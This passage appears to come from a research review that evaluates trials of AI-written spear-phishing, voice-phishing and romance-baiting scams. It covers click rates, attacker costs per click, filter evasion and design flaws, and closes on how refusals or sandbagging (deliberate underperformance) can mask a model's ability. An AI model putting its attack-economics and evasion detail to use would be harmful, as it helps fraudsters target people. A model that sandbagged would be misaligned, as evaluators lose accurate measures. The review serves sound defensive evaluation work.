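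Francia and colleagues also did not include an email without personal information or one tailored to the wrong person. The 2.40-point difference therefore measures the effect of adding detail to an email that already names the recipient's employer.

### Why some details raised suspicion

Participants explained what had made their most and least convincing emails believable or suspicious. Of 329 comments about how well an email fitted their work, 220 were positive and 109 were negative. Some emails contained mistakes about the participant's job. One asked a participant to bring lesson plans, and the participant wrote, "I don't do lesson plans". Another mentioned an events team that the participant's workplace didn't have. Others were too vague, such as an invitation that gave no details about the conference.

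An email with accurate details could still seem suspicious if it came through a channel the recipient didn't expect. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 counted against the email. One participant would have looked for a document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking a link, and another would have expected a phone call. A model may have information about what someone is working on but not about how their colleagues discuss it. Requests to verify an account or send sensitive documents also put people off, however professional the email looked.

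Participants had supplied the facts themselves, so many of these mistakes probably came from details GPT-4o invented to go with those facts. An attacker who relied on an old staff page would make more mistakes.

Tailoring a message with wrong personal data can be less effective than not tailoring it at all. In the 2023 political experiment, generic messages significantly outperformed falsely tailored ones, by about 3 points. Caffier and colleagues also found that readers rated GPT-4.5's appeals as less persuasive when they suited a different kind of person, but mismatch made no significant difference to the ratings of human-written appeals. A fraudster with unreliable data might therefore do better with a generic email.

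### Why tailoring may matter more in phishing

Tailored phishing emails have also drawn more clicks than generic ones in the field, while the largest persuasion experiment found that tailoring added less than half a point. This is probably because a phishing email has to appear to fit the recipient's circumstances before its request can have any effect, whereas an argument for a higher minimum wage can work on anyone who reads it.

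If 20% of recipients believe a generic email is genuine and half of those click, the click rate is 10%. If a colleague's name persuades 40% that the email is genuine, and half of those still click, the click rate doubles to 20%, even though the request is no more attractive. Tailoring can't help at this step in a persuasion study, because participants are paid to read the message. Strangers who receive a political email aren't paid to read it, so tailoring might help there too.

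The participants' comments only partly support this explanation. Participants knew every email was fake, so they were mostly judging whether it could pass as real. Their answers can't show whether tailoring makes people more willing to act on an email they believe.

The kind of information could also explain the difference, since the persuasion studies mostly used demographics and opinions while the phishing study used facts about work. The flood-budget experiment is some evidence against this, because references to people's jobs and hobbies didn't make its arguments more persuasive. But it didn't use information about coworkers or projects, and participants had no reason to doubt that the assistant was what it appeared to be.

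Another difference is that phishing emails display the personal information they use, while Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to hide it. Concealment is unlikely to explain the small effect in their experiment. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had tailored the ads to personality, and this didn't detectably weaken the effect. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues likewise found that pop-up warnings didn't remove the advantage of personality-tailored political ads.

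The contrast may also arise partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Francia and colleagues asked how convincing an email seemed, and Matz and colleagues mostly asked people to rate ads or state what they would pay. The political experiments that found little effect measured opinions on the issue itself. People can find a message more convincing without changing their minds, so a gain of 2.40 points in convincingness can't be compared directly with a gain of 0.43 points in opinion.

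### A trial that would separate the explanations

The decisive comparison would test both tasks in one trial and measure the same outcome for each. One model would write unsolicited emails of equal length, each with a harmless link. Half would ask the recipient to do something routine at work, and half would argue for a policy and link to a petition. Within each half, the model would write emails under five conditions: with no personal information, with demographic facts, with the recipient's stated views, with facts about the recipient's work, or with facts about someone else's work. The sender and scenario would stay the same within each task, because Francia and colleagues call for a design that controls sender and detail independently.

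If workplace facts are simply better information, they should raise clicks in both halves. If they work by making an email look genuine, they should raise clicks much more for the work request. The researchers could test the second explanation directly by sending some of the work requests through a channel that recipients already trust. If that explanation is right, most of the advantage of tailoring should disappear, because recipients would already believe the sender is genuine.

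Even a reduced version would have to be large. Suppose generic emails get a 10% click rate in both halves, and workplace facts raise it to 15% for the work request but leave the petition at 10%. Detecting that difference with 95% power would take about 2,100 independent recipients in each of four groups, or roughly 8,300 in all. A disclosed survey like the one by Francia and colleagues would be cheaper. It could hold the scenario constant and add generic and falsely tailored emails, but it would still measure what people say they would do.

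## Running a spear-phishing trial

In a spear-phishing trial, researchers send harmless phishing emails to real inboxes and record what recipients do, including how many click. The researchers first gather public information about each target, and then a model or a person writes the messages. At the end, the researchers tell all recipients what the emails were.

Most published trials report a single number from this process, the click rate. It can't show where a model helped, because several things have to go right before anyone clicks, and at least one more before anyone loses anything:

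victims = targets × share delivered × share opened × share of openers who click × share of clickers who disclose something

Suppose two models each raise the click rate from 5% to 10%, one by getting twice as many emails past the spam filter and the other by writing a request that is twice as convincing. A better filter would stop the model that evades filters but do nothing about the convincing one. An evaluator who wants to tell them apart has to measure each stage separately:

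| Stage | What to record | What a click rate alone hides |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Share of targets with any public information, and share of profiles that describe the right person | Targets the model can't tailor anything to |
| Writing | Time and money per message | Whether the model saves labour |
| Delivery | Share of emails that reach the inbox | Emails that filters stop |
| Opening | Share of delivered emails that people open | Whether the subject line or the text did the work |
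| Click | Share of openers who follow the link | – |
| Disclosure | Share of clickers who enter a password or other details | People who click out of curiosity and then stop |
| Informing recipients | Why people clicked or didn't, and who never replied | Inboxes that nobody reads |

Email opens are the hardest of these to measure. Trackers usually rely on a tiny image that loads with the email, but some mail programs block such images and others load them before the recipient opens the message. Security software can also follow links automatically, which adds false clicks.

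### Trials with university volunteers

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, ran an early trial with 112 volunteers at a university. One group received an existing scam email aimed at Starbucks customers. The other three groups each received a different email offering a $25 Starbucks gift card. GPT-4 wrote the first. The researchers wrote the second using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing look credible and relevant. GPT-4 wrote the third, guided by the same rules.

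Only 77 volunteers replied to the follow-up message. Some of the rest may never have seen the phishing email, so the researchers calculated the click rates both with and without the people who had shown no sign of activity:

| Email | Everyone counted | Inactive people left out |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scam | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Human, using the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4, guided by the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

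The human-written email has a much higher click rate when everyone is counted, but the guided GPT-4 email is slightly ahead when inactive people are left out. Anyone who clicked counts as active, so leaving out inactive people removes only people who didn't click and can only raise the click rate. It removed almost half of the guided GPT-4 group but only about an eighth of the group that received the human-written email. Counting everyone is safer because it preserves the randomisation.

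In a 2024 trial with 101 volunteers, Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from mid-2024, to automate the research on targets as well as the writing of emails. For one group, a person checked each email and could change it before it was sent. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
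| Generic scam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Automated AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

Human reviewers added almost nothing. They changed the text of 48% of the emails they checked, but three quarters of those edits were minor, such as swapping a word or two.

The automated research found correct and sufficient information in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it described the wrong person. Volunteers had given their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find, so a criminal starting with only a list of names would probably make more mistakes.

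*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compares that 88% with 25% for 2023, but the 2023 figure measures the quality of the writing, which the 88% does not. It is the share of AI emails that needed no changes, and that share rose from 25% to 71%. The 2023 percentages could have come from as few as four emails.

They also report that in 11 of the human experts' 24 emails, the link accidentally covered a whole block of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). The difference could easily be chance, but it makes the tie between the AI and the experts even less certain than the wide intervals suggest.

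Of the recipients who explained their reactions, about 40% in the two AI groups said that personal relevance had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the generic group. The sender's address was the most common reason recipients gave for suspicion.

### A trial with 7,741 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in August 2026) describes a far larger trial at a German university. The trial was part of the university's phishing awareness training. Staff received a notice a week beforehand that test emails would come at some point and that they should delete anything suspicious.

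The researchers assumed an attacker who has only a list of email addresses. Web searches found public information on 4,010 of the 7,741 staff (52%). Of these 4,010, 3,310 received an email tailored by AI, 100 received one tailored by a human, and 600 received a generic email. The other 3,731 staff could only receive generic emails.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
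|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

One senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the human-tailored emails, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. The researcher had the same information and invented senders as the AI, so this is a fairly clean comparison of their skill. The researcher got 2.3 times as many clicks per delivered email as the AI.

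The trial used AI models that were weak by current standards. Three small open models wrote the tailored emails: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). They came out between September 2024 and January 2025, 19 to 23 months before the paper appeared. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, wrote the generic AI email.

Czybik and colleagues chose models they could run on their own hardware, partly for privacy and partly because a cautious criminal would avoid leaving records with an AI company. In a small test with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. The 10% figure is therefore probably too low for a criminal willing to use a leading model, though the trial can't show by how much.

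They are also wrong to treat the human's 24.2% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, because seven minutes of one person's work doesn't limit how persuasive an email can be.

Surprisingly, AI tailoring worked worst on the people it had the most to say about:

| Length of the AI's profile | Tailored by AI | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
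| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the specific details that make an email convincing. But the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile, only slightly less than the 18% for a short or medium one. Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are mostly established academics, who have learned to ignore the many unsolicited invitations they get to conferences and collaborations. The tailored emails were mostly invitations of this kind, so this would explain why these people resisted them but clicked on generic emails about as often as their colleagues did.

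### What "almost triples" compares

In Czybik and colleagues' trial, AI tailoring multiplied the click rate by 2.6, from 3.9% to 10.4% of delivered emails. They report the second rate as 10.0% because they divide those clicks by emails sent, though they use emails delivered for the other rates. They also report that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate and that personalisation multiplies it by 2.74. The 2.74 comes from combining all the tailored emails, including those tailored by a human, which gives a click rate of 10.8%.

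More importantly, the two groups contain different kinds of people. Everyone who received a tailored email had public information online, while most people who received a generic one had none. Among staff who received generic emails, 5.9% of those with public information clicked (32 of 547), compared with 3.6% of those without (112 of 3,106). Some of the apparent effect of tailoring therefore comes from who received the tailored emails.

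The fair comparison is among people with public information, because the researchers randomly assigned them to tailored or generic emails. In this group, the click rate was 5.9% for generic emails and 10.4% for tailored ones, a ratio of 1.8 with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.5. The effect is still clear, but well short of tripling.

For an attack on the whole university, the ratio is even lower, because the attacker can't tailor emails to the 48% of staff without public information. At the observed rates, sending everyone a generic email would produce about 326 clicks. Tailoring the emails wherever possible would produce about 512, or 1.6 times as many.

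The $150 budget that Czybik and colleagues give for the 3,310 people appears to be a mistake. It works out to about $0.045 per email, but they also give a cost of about $0.03. Their detailed accounts list about $20 for web searches and $100 for computing to produce 4,010 emails, which confirms that $0.03 is right. At that rate, emails for 3,310 people would cost about $99.

### Cost per click

The human's emails got more than twice as many clicks as the AI's, but each took seven minutes of skilled work. The table below shows what 1,000 emails to staff with public information would cost at the click rates in the German trial, counting every email sent. It uses two hourly wages from Heiding and colleagues, the US average of $34.55 and a global average of $2.25, and their estimate that sending an email costs about one cent.

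| Email | Clicks | Cost | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 53 | $10 | $0.19 |
| Tailored by AI | 100 | $40 | $0.40 |
| Tailored by a human at $2.25 an hour | 240 | $273 | $1.14 |
| Tailored by a human at $34.55 an hour | 240 | $4,041 | $16.84 |

The AI therefore gets fewer clicks per message than the human, but each click costs between a third and a fortieth as much. Clicks from generic email cost even less, so an attacker with unlimited addresses and no fear of getting caught would do best per dollar by sending generic scams, as criminals long have. Tailoring is worth its cost when the list of targets is limited, such as the staff of one organisation. In this example, tailoring by AI adds 46 clicks for $30, or $0.65 for each extra click.

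Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a click earns. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful attack brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, which makes a click worth about $3.20. They took the 2.35% from ordinary marketing because they found no credible estimate for phishing. However, *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) cites research on real attacks which found that at least 7.42% of visitors to phishing sites gave up their credentials and later suffered fraudulent transactions. At that rate, a click would be worth about $10.

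Even at $3.20, AI tailoring easily pays for itself. Human tailoring would lose money at US wages, but at $2.25 an hour it would also pay for itself, since each extra click it gets over AI tailoring costs about $1.66. A gang with skilled, badly paid writers and a short list of targets could therefore earn more by using them instead of the AI. The writers would be slower, though. A person would need 117 hours for 1,000 emails, or about seven minutes each, while the AI needed about 45 seconds each on a single graphics processor.

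These costs exclude building the system, which took Heiding and colleagues an estimated 260 hours, worth about $16,000. At the click rates in the German trial and $3.20 per click, AI tailoring earns about $120 more per 1,000 emails than generic email, so an attacker would need around 135,000 targets with public information to recover the $16,000. An attacker who already had the software would need far fewer.

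Heiding and colleagues also claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. This claim deserves little weight because they count half an hour of labour for every email in the expert group, although the experts wrote one email and sent it to everyone. They also count 15 minutes for each copy of the generic scam. Spreading the experts' half hour over their 24 recipients would reduce the expert group's cost per click to about $1.35 at US wages, compared with about $1.16 for the automated AI, for which they count one minute of human time per email.

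### Untailored AI emails in large organisations

Several large trials have tested AI as a writer of generic phishing. Bethany and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 9,000 employees of a large public university. The emails imitated lateral phishing, in which an attacker takes over someone's account and uses it to email that person's colleagues. A language model wrote some, and communications professionals wrote others.

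Overall, the model's emails were as effective as the professionals'. The two did about equally well when the sender appeared to be the recipient's supervisor, but the model did significantly better with emails about current events at the university. The system recorded separately who opened an email, who clicked and who entered login details, so researchers could distinguish curiosity from a loss of credentials. Student workers were the most likely to click and to enter data. In a questionnaire, 34 people who had entered data mainly cited the sender's identity, the email's relevance and its urgency.

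*The impact of emerging phishing threats* (Weinz et al., 2025) tested ordinary phishing, QR codes and AI-written emails on employees of three organisations. Czybik and colleagues report that the study had 36,699 participants and click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and that the AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones.

The generic emails in the German trial fit this pattern. The AI-written emails got 3.7% and the human-written ones 4.1%, with a 95% interval on the difference of about −1.6 to +0.9 percentage points. A model that writes one email for everybody seems to match a competent writer, and it saves little labour. The main gain is for attackers who couldn't write a convincing email themselves, but none of these trials included such people as a baseline.

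### Older volunteers

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails. Twelve people clicked, a click rate of 11% per person but only 4.5% across the 268 emails. Only the 4.5% rate is comparable to trials that sent each person one email, because people who receive three emails have three chances to click.

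The researchers describe the 12 people as "compromised", but clicking led straight to a page explaining the study, so nobody had the chance to disclose anything. The trial shows that some older people click on AI-written phishing emails. It had no generic or human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether using AI made clicks more likely.

The trial also can't rank the models. Meta's models got 8 clicks from 91 emails, xAI's Grok got 3 from 83, and DeepSeek got none from 40. With so few clicks, chance could explain much of the difference. The emails also used different templates, so a model may have scored well because its template was more convincing.

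### Why the click rates differ so much

| Trial | Recipients | What recipients expected | AI's click rate | Human writers' click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues (2023) | 112 university volunteers | Marketing emails | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues (2024) | 101 university volunteers | Marketing emails | 54% | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | A study about emails | 4.5% | – |
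| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff | Phishing training | 10.4% | 24.2% |

Recruitment probably explains much of the gap between the two trials of tailored email. The volunteers in the 2024 trial had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and had just told the researchers what they studied or worked on, so an email about a research opportunity in their field was close to what they expected. The German staff hadn't volunteered, took part in regular phishing training, and knew more test emails were coming. The warning probably lowered all their click rates, but it could also change the ratio between them if it made staff better at spotting one kind of email than another.

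The human writers also worked differently in the two trials. The 2024 experts used one email for their whole group, while the human in the German trial tailored each email to its target. AI matched the experts' shared email but did much worse than the tailored human emails, although the trials also used different models and different people. Anyone claiming that AI performs "on par with human experts" therefore needs to state how much time the experts had and whether they wrote to each target separately.

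Mail filters also affect the results, but most trials exclude their effect. In the 2024 trial, mail providers blocked some generic scam emails during testing but none of the AI's. Heiding and colleagues wanted to measure how people respond, so they dropped the blocked emails or reworded them until they got through. The published comparison therefore leaves out any help AI may give attackers in getting past filters.

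That omission could matter more than the click rate. Bethany and colleagues report that about 5% of phishing attempts got past their university's automatic filters. If filters stopped 95% of generic scams and none of the AI's emails, delivery alone would give the AI a twentyfold advantage. This is an extreme case, because filters also react to where an email comes from and how many emails its sender has sent. In the German trial, the university's filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails, but the researchers had put their server on its list of approved senders.

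Better filters could also reverse the advantage. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate emails for suspicion, and it flagged all 51 AI-written emails from their trial and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that the filter would be usable, since one that wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail would still flag none of the 18 about 15% of the time.

Even when filters don't block emails, delivery rates can differ between groups. Among German staff without public information, 88% of the human-written generic emails arrived but only 79% of the AI-written ones. The researchers had assigned these people to groups of about 1,865 at random, and chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, so something about the emails or how the system sent them must have differed. Counting only delivered emails hides this problem, while counting every email sent makes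 the AI's writing look worse than it was. Publishing both counts, as Czybik and colleagues did, lets readers check for differences in delivery.

Researchers must also decide whether to count people who never respond. In the 2024 trial, only 60 of the 101 volunteers either clicked or claimed their gift card within a week. Of those 60, 44 clicked, so the click rate was 73% among active people and 44% overall. The higher figure may better reflect how often people click when they read their email. But removing inactive people can distort the comparison between groups, as the 2023 results show, so it should be a secondary analysis.

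### One lure per group is not enough

The lure is the story that an email uses to get a click, such as an expiring password or an invitation to a conference. In most of these trials, each group of generic or human-written emails used a single lure. The result therefore depends on both the writer and the lure, and adding more recipients cannot separate their effects.

Results from the German university give an idea of how much the choice of lure matters. Its two previous training campaigns, in 2024, used password lures for Outlook and Webex and got click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. In the new trial, a similar password lure for a file-sharing service got 4.1%, and the AI's invitation to a survey got 3.7%. None of these emails was tailored, but the highest rate is 1.9 times the lowest, about as large as the effect of AI tailoring in the fair comparison. The lure may not explain the whole range,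 because the campaigns reached partly different staff at different times.

Many of the tailored emails in that trial were also academic invitations, while the generic emails were about passwords and a survey. Part of the 1.8 ratio could come from academics finding invitations more appealing than password resets. Either a generic conference invitation or emails tailored to the wrong person would have tested this.

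People also react differently to the same lure. In the 2023 trial, some volunteers clicked because they wanted the free coffee gift card, while others were suspicious because they didn't expect companies to give things away. A trial that uses only that offer measures both how well the model writes and how a particular group feels about the offer.

The click rates for the four generic lures at the German university have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If lures in general vary that much and each group in a trial gets one lure at random, the measured difference between two equally skilled writers would have a 95% range of about 4 points either way, even with unlimited recipients. With click rates near 5%, one writer could easily appear twice as good as the other. Using ten lures per group would narrow the range to about 1.3 points either way.

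A trial can do better by giving every writer the same set of lures. The AI and the human would each write a password email, a conference invitation, a delivery notice and so on, and the evaluator would compare their emails for each lure. Because Bethany and colleagues compared writers this way, they could see that the model had an advantage with current events but not with messages from a supervisor. Using ten lures doesn't require more recipients, since each group of 2,000 people can be split into ten sets of 200. The extra emails take a few more hours to write, and the hours the human writers spend also give the evaluator a better estimate of what their emails cost.

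## Testing frauds that build trust over days

A phishing trial can stop at the click because the email already contains the request. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone by text, often for weeks or months, before steering them towards a fake investment platform. The early messages ask for nothing and contain no link, so there is no click to count. An evaluator has to measure whether people keep talking, whether they come to trust the stranger, and whether they later do what the stranger asks:

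victims = people contacted × share who reply × share still talking when the request comes × share who comply

Suppose a scammer contacts 10,000 people, 5% reply, 20% of those are still talking a month later, and 10% of those pay. That makes 10 victims. A model that kept twice as many people talking would raise that to 20, even if it was no better at asking for money. Trust isn't in the formula because it does no financial harm by itself, but measuring it helps explain why people stay and comply.

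Filters that check one message at a time miss scams that build trust over days. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on 250 synthetic week-long conversations that stopped before any request for money. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of tax-scam conversations but only 2% of romance-baiting ones, and those were false alarms.

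### Inside the scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside the industry between 2022 and 2025, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 had other roles, such as team leader or money launderer. The insiders said that low-level workers find people who reply, use scripts to build their trust, and then pass them to senior staff who take the money.

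The paper's best-known figure is that 87% of the labour consists of conversation that could be automated. This is the share of workers in one division in Myanmar, about 260 of roughly 300 people, who worked on the stages before money changes hands. The researchers mapped the division from survivors' accounts and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. The claim that a model could do this work is a separate inference, based on the work being scripted, repetitive and text-based.

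All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said ChatGPT was part of their daily work, mainly for translating, polishing and drafting replies. Gressel and colleagues heard of no operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than a model.

Scam workers already use AI models, so comparing a model with a baseline of unaided people shows what full automation might change, but not how much the model helps scammers now.

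### Seven days with two partners

Thirty-two volunteers from a university community and its networks enrolled in the trial, and 22 finished. Each spent a week texting two partners and believed both were human. One was a person from the lead researcher's university who had six hours of training. The other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Both partners followed daily plans drawn from scam playbooks but kept the friendship platonic. On the seventh day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app, as a proxy for joining a fake investment platform.

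In an exit survey, participants rated each partner from 1 to 5 on statements adapted from three established questionnaires. The AI scored higher on every scale:

| Scale | What it covers | p-value | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliableness (Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale) | Would this person keep a promise? | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Emotional trust (same questionnaire) | Could I confide in them safely? | 0.004 | 0.70 |
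| Virtual trust (Virtual Environment Interpersonal Trust Scale) | Did I feel able to trust them online? | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Connection (Connection During Conversations Scale) | Did talking to them make me feel closer and less lonely? | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.007 | 0.64 |

The overall p-value of 0.007 means that if people really trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7 of every 1,000 such trials. Gressel and colleagues label the last column *r*, which usually means a correlation, but the numbers match the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If so, the 95% interval for the overall result runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.1 standard deviations, so the AI's true lead could be slight or very large.

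The AI's lead was clearest for emotional trust and connection, and weaker for reliableness and virtual trust. A scammer who wants someone's savings may need to seem reliable as well as warm, but 22 people are too few to show that the AI was better at seeming warm than at seeming reliable.

### What the compliance result can support

The AI got 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but publish neither the counts nor a statistical test. The counts closest to these percentages are 10 of 22 and 4 of 22, which give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 27–65% and 7–39%.

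Because the same people met both partners, the result of the right test depends on how many installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the p-value is 0.03, below the usual 0.05 threshold. With any less overlap, it is above the threshold, reaching 0.18 if nobody installed both. The evidence that people obeyed the AI more than the human is therefore weaker than the evidence that they trusted it more.

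The ten people who withdrew add further uncertainty. If all ten would have refused both requests, the rates fall to 31% and 13%.

A more basic problem is that the trial had no comparison group that received the request without a week of conversation first. The partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, and some participants might have installed an app for any researcher who asked. The trial therefore can't show how much of either rate came from the relationship. Participants also filled in the trust survey after the request, so the request itself may have changed how much they trusted their partner.

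### Which side the design favoured

| Feature of the trial | Whom it could have favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI first mentioned its app on day 5 | AI | The request had two days of preparation |
| The AI suggested a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app | Either | One app may simply have appealed more |
| The humans were not professional scammers | AI | Real workers have months of practice |
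| The humans did not have a scam worker's caseload | Human | Real workers juggle dozens of chats |
| Participants had to talk to both partners daily | Probably the human | People couldn't drop the partner they found duller |
| The models date from 2024 and early 2025 | Human | Newer models may do better |
| Installing a safe app cost almost nothing | Unclear | It probably raised both rates |

The daily requirement probably helped the human partners. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and without the requirement some might have stopped answering the human altogether. The requirement also removed the stage at which most real targets stop replying, so the trial provides little evidence about whether an AI can hold a stranger's attention.

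The same imbalance suggests that some of the AI's lead came from being more attentive and available. In the contest with elite debaters, AI's advantage vanished when researchers limited its speed and message length, and something similar might happen here. Targets would be no safer, since scammers have no reason to impose such limits, but a well-staffed human operation could close part of the gap.

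After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, because nearly all the participants who had voiced doubts during the week decided that the partner was human. Hindsight can make people overestimate how suspicious they were, but it can't by itself lead them to the right answer, so the conversations must have contained real clues. A scam victim would have the same clues, but no human partner for comparison and nobody to tell them that an AI was involved.

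### Voice calls and other conversations

Other trials test shorter contact. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, used an AI to phone 240 people who were playing a company secretary. Each took three calls, and in one of them the AI tried to extract a fictitious secret, such as a password. The AI got the secret from 52% of participants. The rate was 77% among people who had received no warning and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning. The study had no human callers for comparison, and participants lost nothing by giving away an invented secret.

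Longer calls succeeded less often. Figueiredo and colleagues call the effect slight, but their coefficient of −0.0224 per second implies that the odds of success fell by about three quarters with each extra minute. Refusals may have made the calls longer. Still, the pattern is a reason not to use a single call to predict the success of a fraud that is supposed to work better with time.

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, with 4,100 US adults. Participants heard a recording or read a transcript of a scam, rather than talking to a caller, and said whether they would comply. Across five scams, 16.5% said they would or might, rising to 36% for a call impersonating a relative in distress. Some AI voices received ratings close to those of human voices. The study also found that AI calls were viable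 for several models and that human calls were unprofitable at US wages, but US wages are the wrong comparison for a scam compound that uses forced labour. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tests fraud less directly, because its clips stopped before the caller asked for anything.

People can also disclose more to a chatbot they trust less. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chat once with one of twelve chatbots. Some chatbots asked for personal details openly, some gave useful answers first, and some also offered sympathy. The sympathetic ones collected less than the other two kinds but more than an ordinary chatbot, and people trusted them about as much as the ordinary one. They also seem to have got more honest answers. Of 40 people caught giving false details, 33 had talked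 to one of the other two kinds and only 4 to a sympathetic one. Counting disclosures without checking their accuracy would have underrated the sympathetic chatbots.

The multi-turn test by Mai and colleagues included romance scams but had no human targets. It found little uplift, which is compatible with the trust result because a model can add little to a scammer's planning and still be very good at winning a target's trust in conversation.

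The best evidence on repeated contact when real money is at stake comes from debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to humans throughout. By the fifth day, the AI had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the humans had. On the first answered call, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word.

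These callers, from 2021 and 2022, used scripts and an obviously synthetic voice, so the result is weak evidence about current models that pass as human. But it shows why a promise or an installed app is a poor proxy for a payment.

### A better trial

A better trial would randomly assign each participant one partner, either a trained person, a person using a model, or a model alone. A fourth group would receive the same request from someone they had never talked to, to show what the relationship adds. Every partner would suggest the same app, for the same reason and on the same day. The trial should use many experienced human partners, perhaps salespeople with several weeks of practice, so that the result doesn't depend on a few personalities.

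Participants would keep their full payment if they stopped replying, so the study could measure whether they choose to stay in touch. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, reports that people in long-running studies sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The researchers should therefore record both how often people come back and how much they like their conversation partner, and measure trust several times before the request.

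The request could come in steps, from installing the app to risking part of a bonus that the researchers had provided and would restore afterwards. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) is a good model for reporting the results. Human callers claiming to be from an invented government agency contacted 644 older adults without warning. Of these, 441 never engaged, 97 engaged but were sceptical, and 106 engaged without scepticism or gave information. That last group is 16% of everyone contacted but 52% of those who engaged. A trial that required participants to engage could produce only the higher figure.

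In half of the AI conversations, a person would take over to make the request. Gressel and colleagues expect specialists to keep making the request even if AI does the rest. No trial has tested whether trust in an AI carries over to the human who replaces it. In the debt collection study, human callers took over from the AI and closed most of the gap within days.

The trial would have to be short enough to keep participants from becoming too attached, and small enough to staff. Detecting a difference between 18% and 46% with 95% power would take about 70 people per group, but detecting a difference between 18% and 28% would take about 460. At 15 minutes a day for three weeks, each group of 460 with human partners would need about 2,400 hours of human conversation. Because the AI's conversations take much less labour, researchers could make its group three times as large as the human one,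 which would cut the human group to about 310 people and 1,600 hours.

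## Drawing out a model's ability and testing without human subjects

No developer could pay for 1,600 hours of human conversation to test every new version of a model. Cheaper tests replace some or all of the people with software, usually another AI model that plays the target or grades the conversation. But any test, with or without people, measures only the performance the evaluator managed to get out of the model. Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, can change a result as much as the choice of baseline.

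### Why a capable model can get a low score

The simplest reason a test can understate a model's ability is that the model refuses to answer. In its GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) reports that a version without the final safety training scored up to 59% on questions about creating a biological threat, depending on the stage of the process. The released version scored zero on every stage because it refused to answer. Anyone who got around the refusals could recover much of the difference.

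A poor instruction can also hide a model's ability. An instruction that had worked best on older models nearly halved GPT-5's effect on political opinions. Without web search, a model can't look up a target's colleagues, so a phishing test leaves out the details that made emails most convincing.

Lack of training for the task also matters, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues could make a small open model much more persuasive. Having a second model choose among candidate replies helped leading commercial models less, possibly because their candidates were more alike. Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

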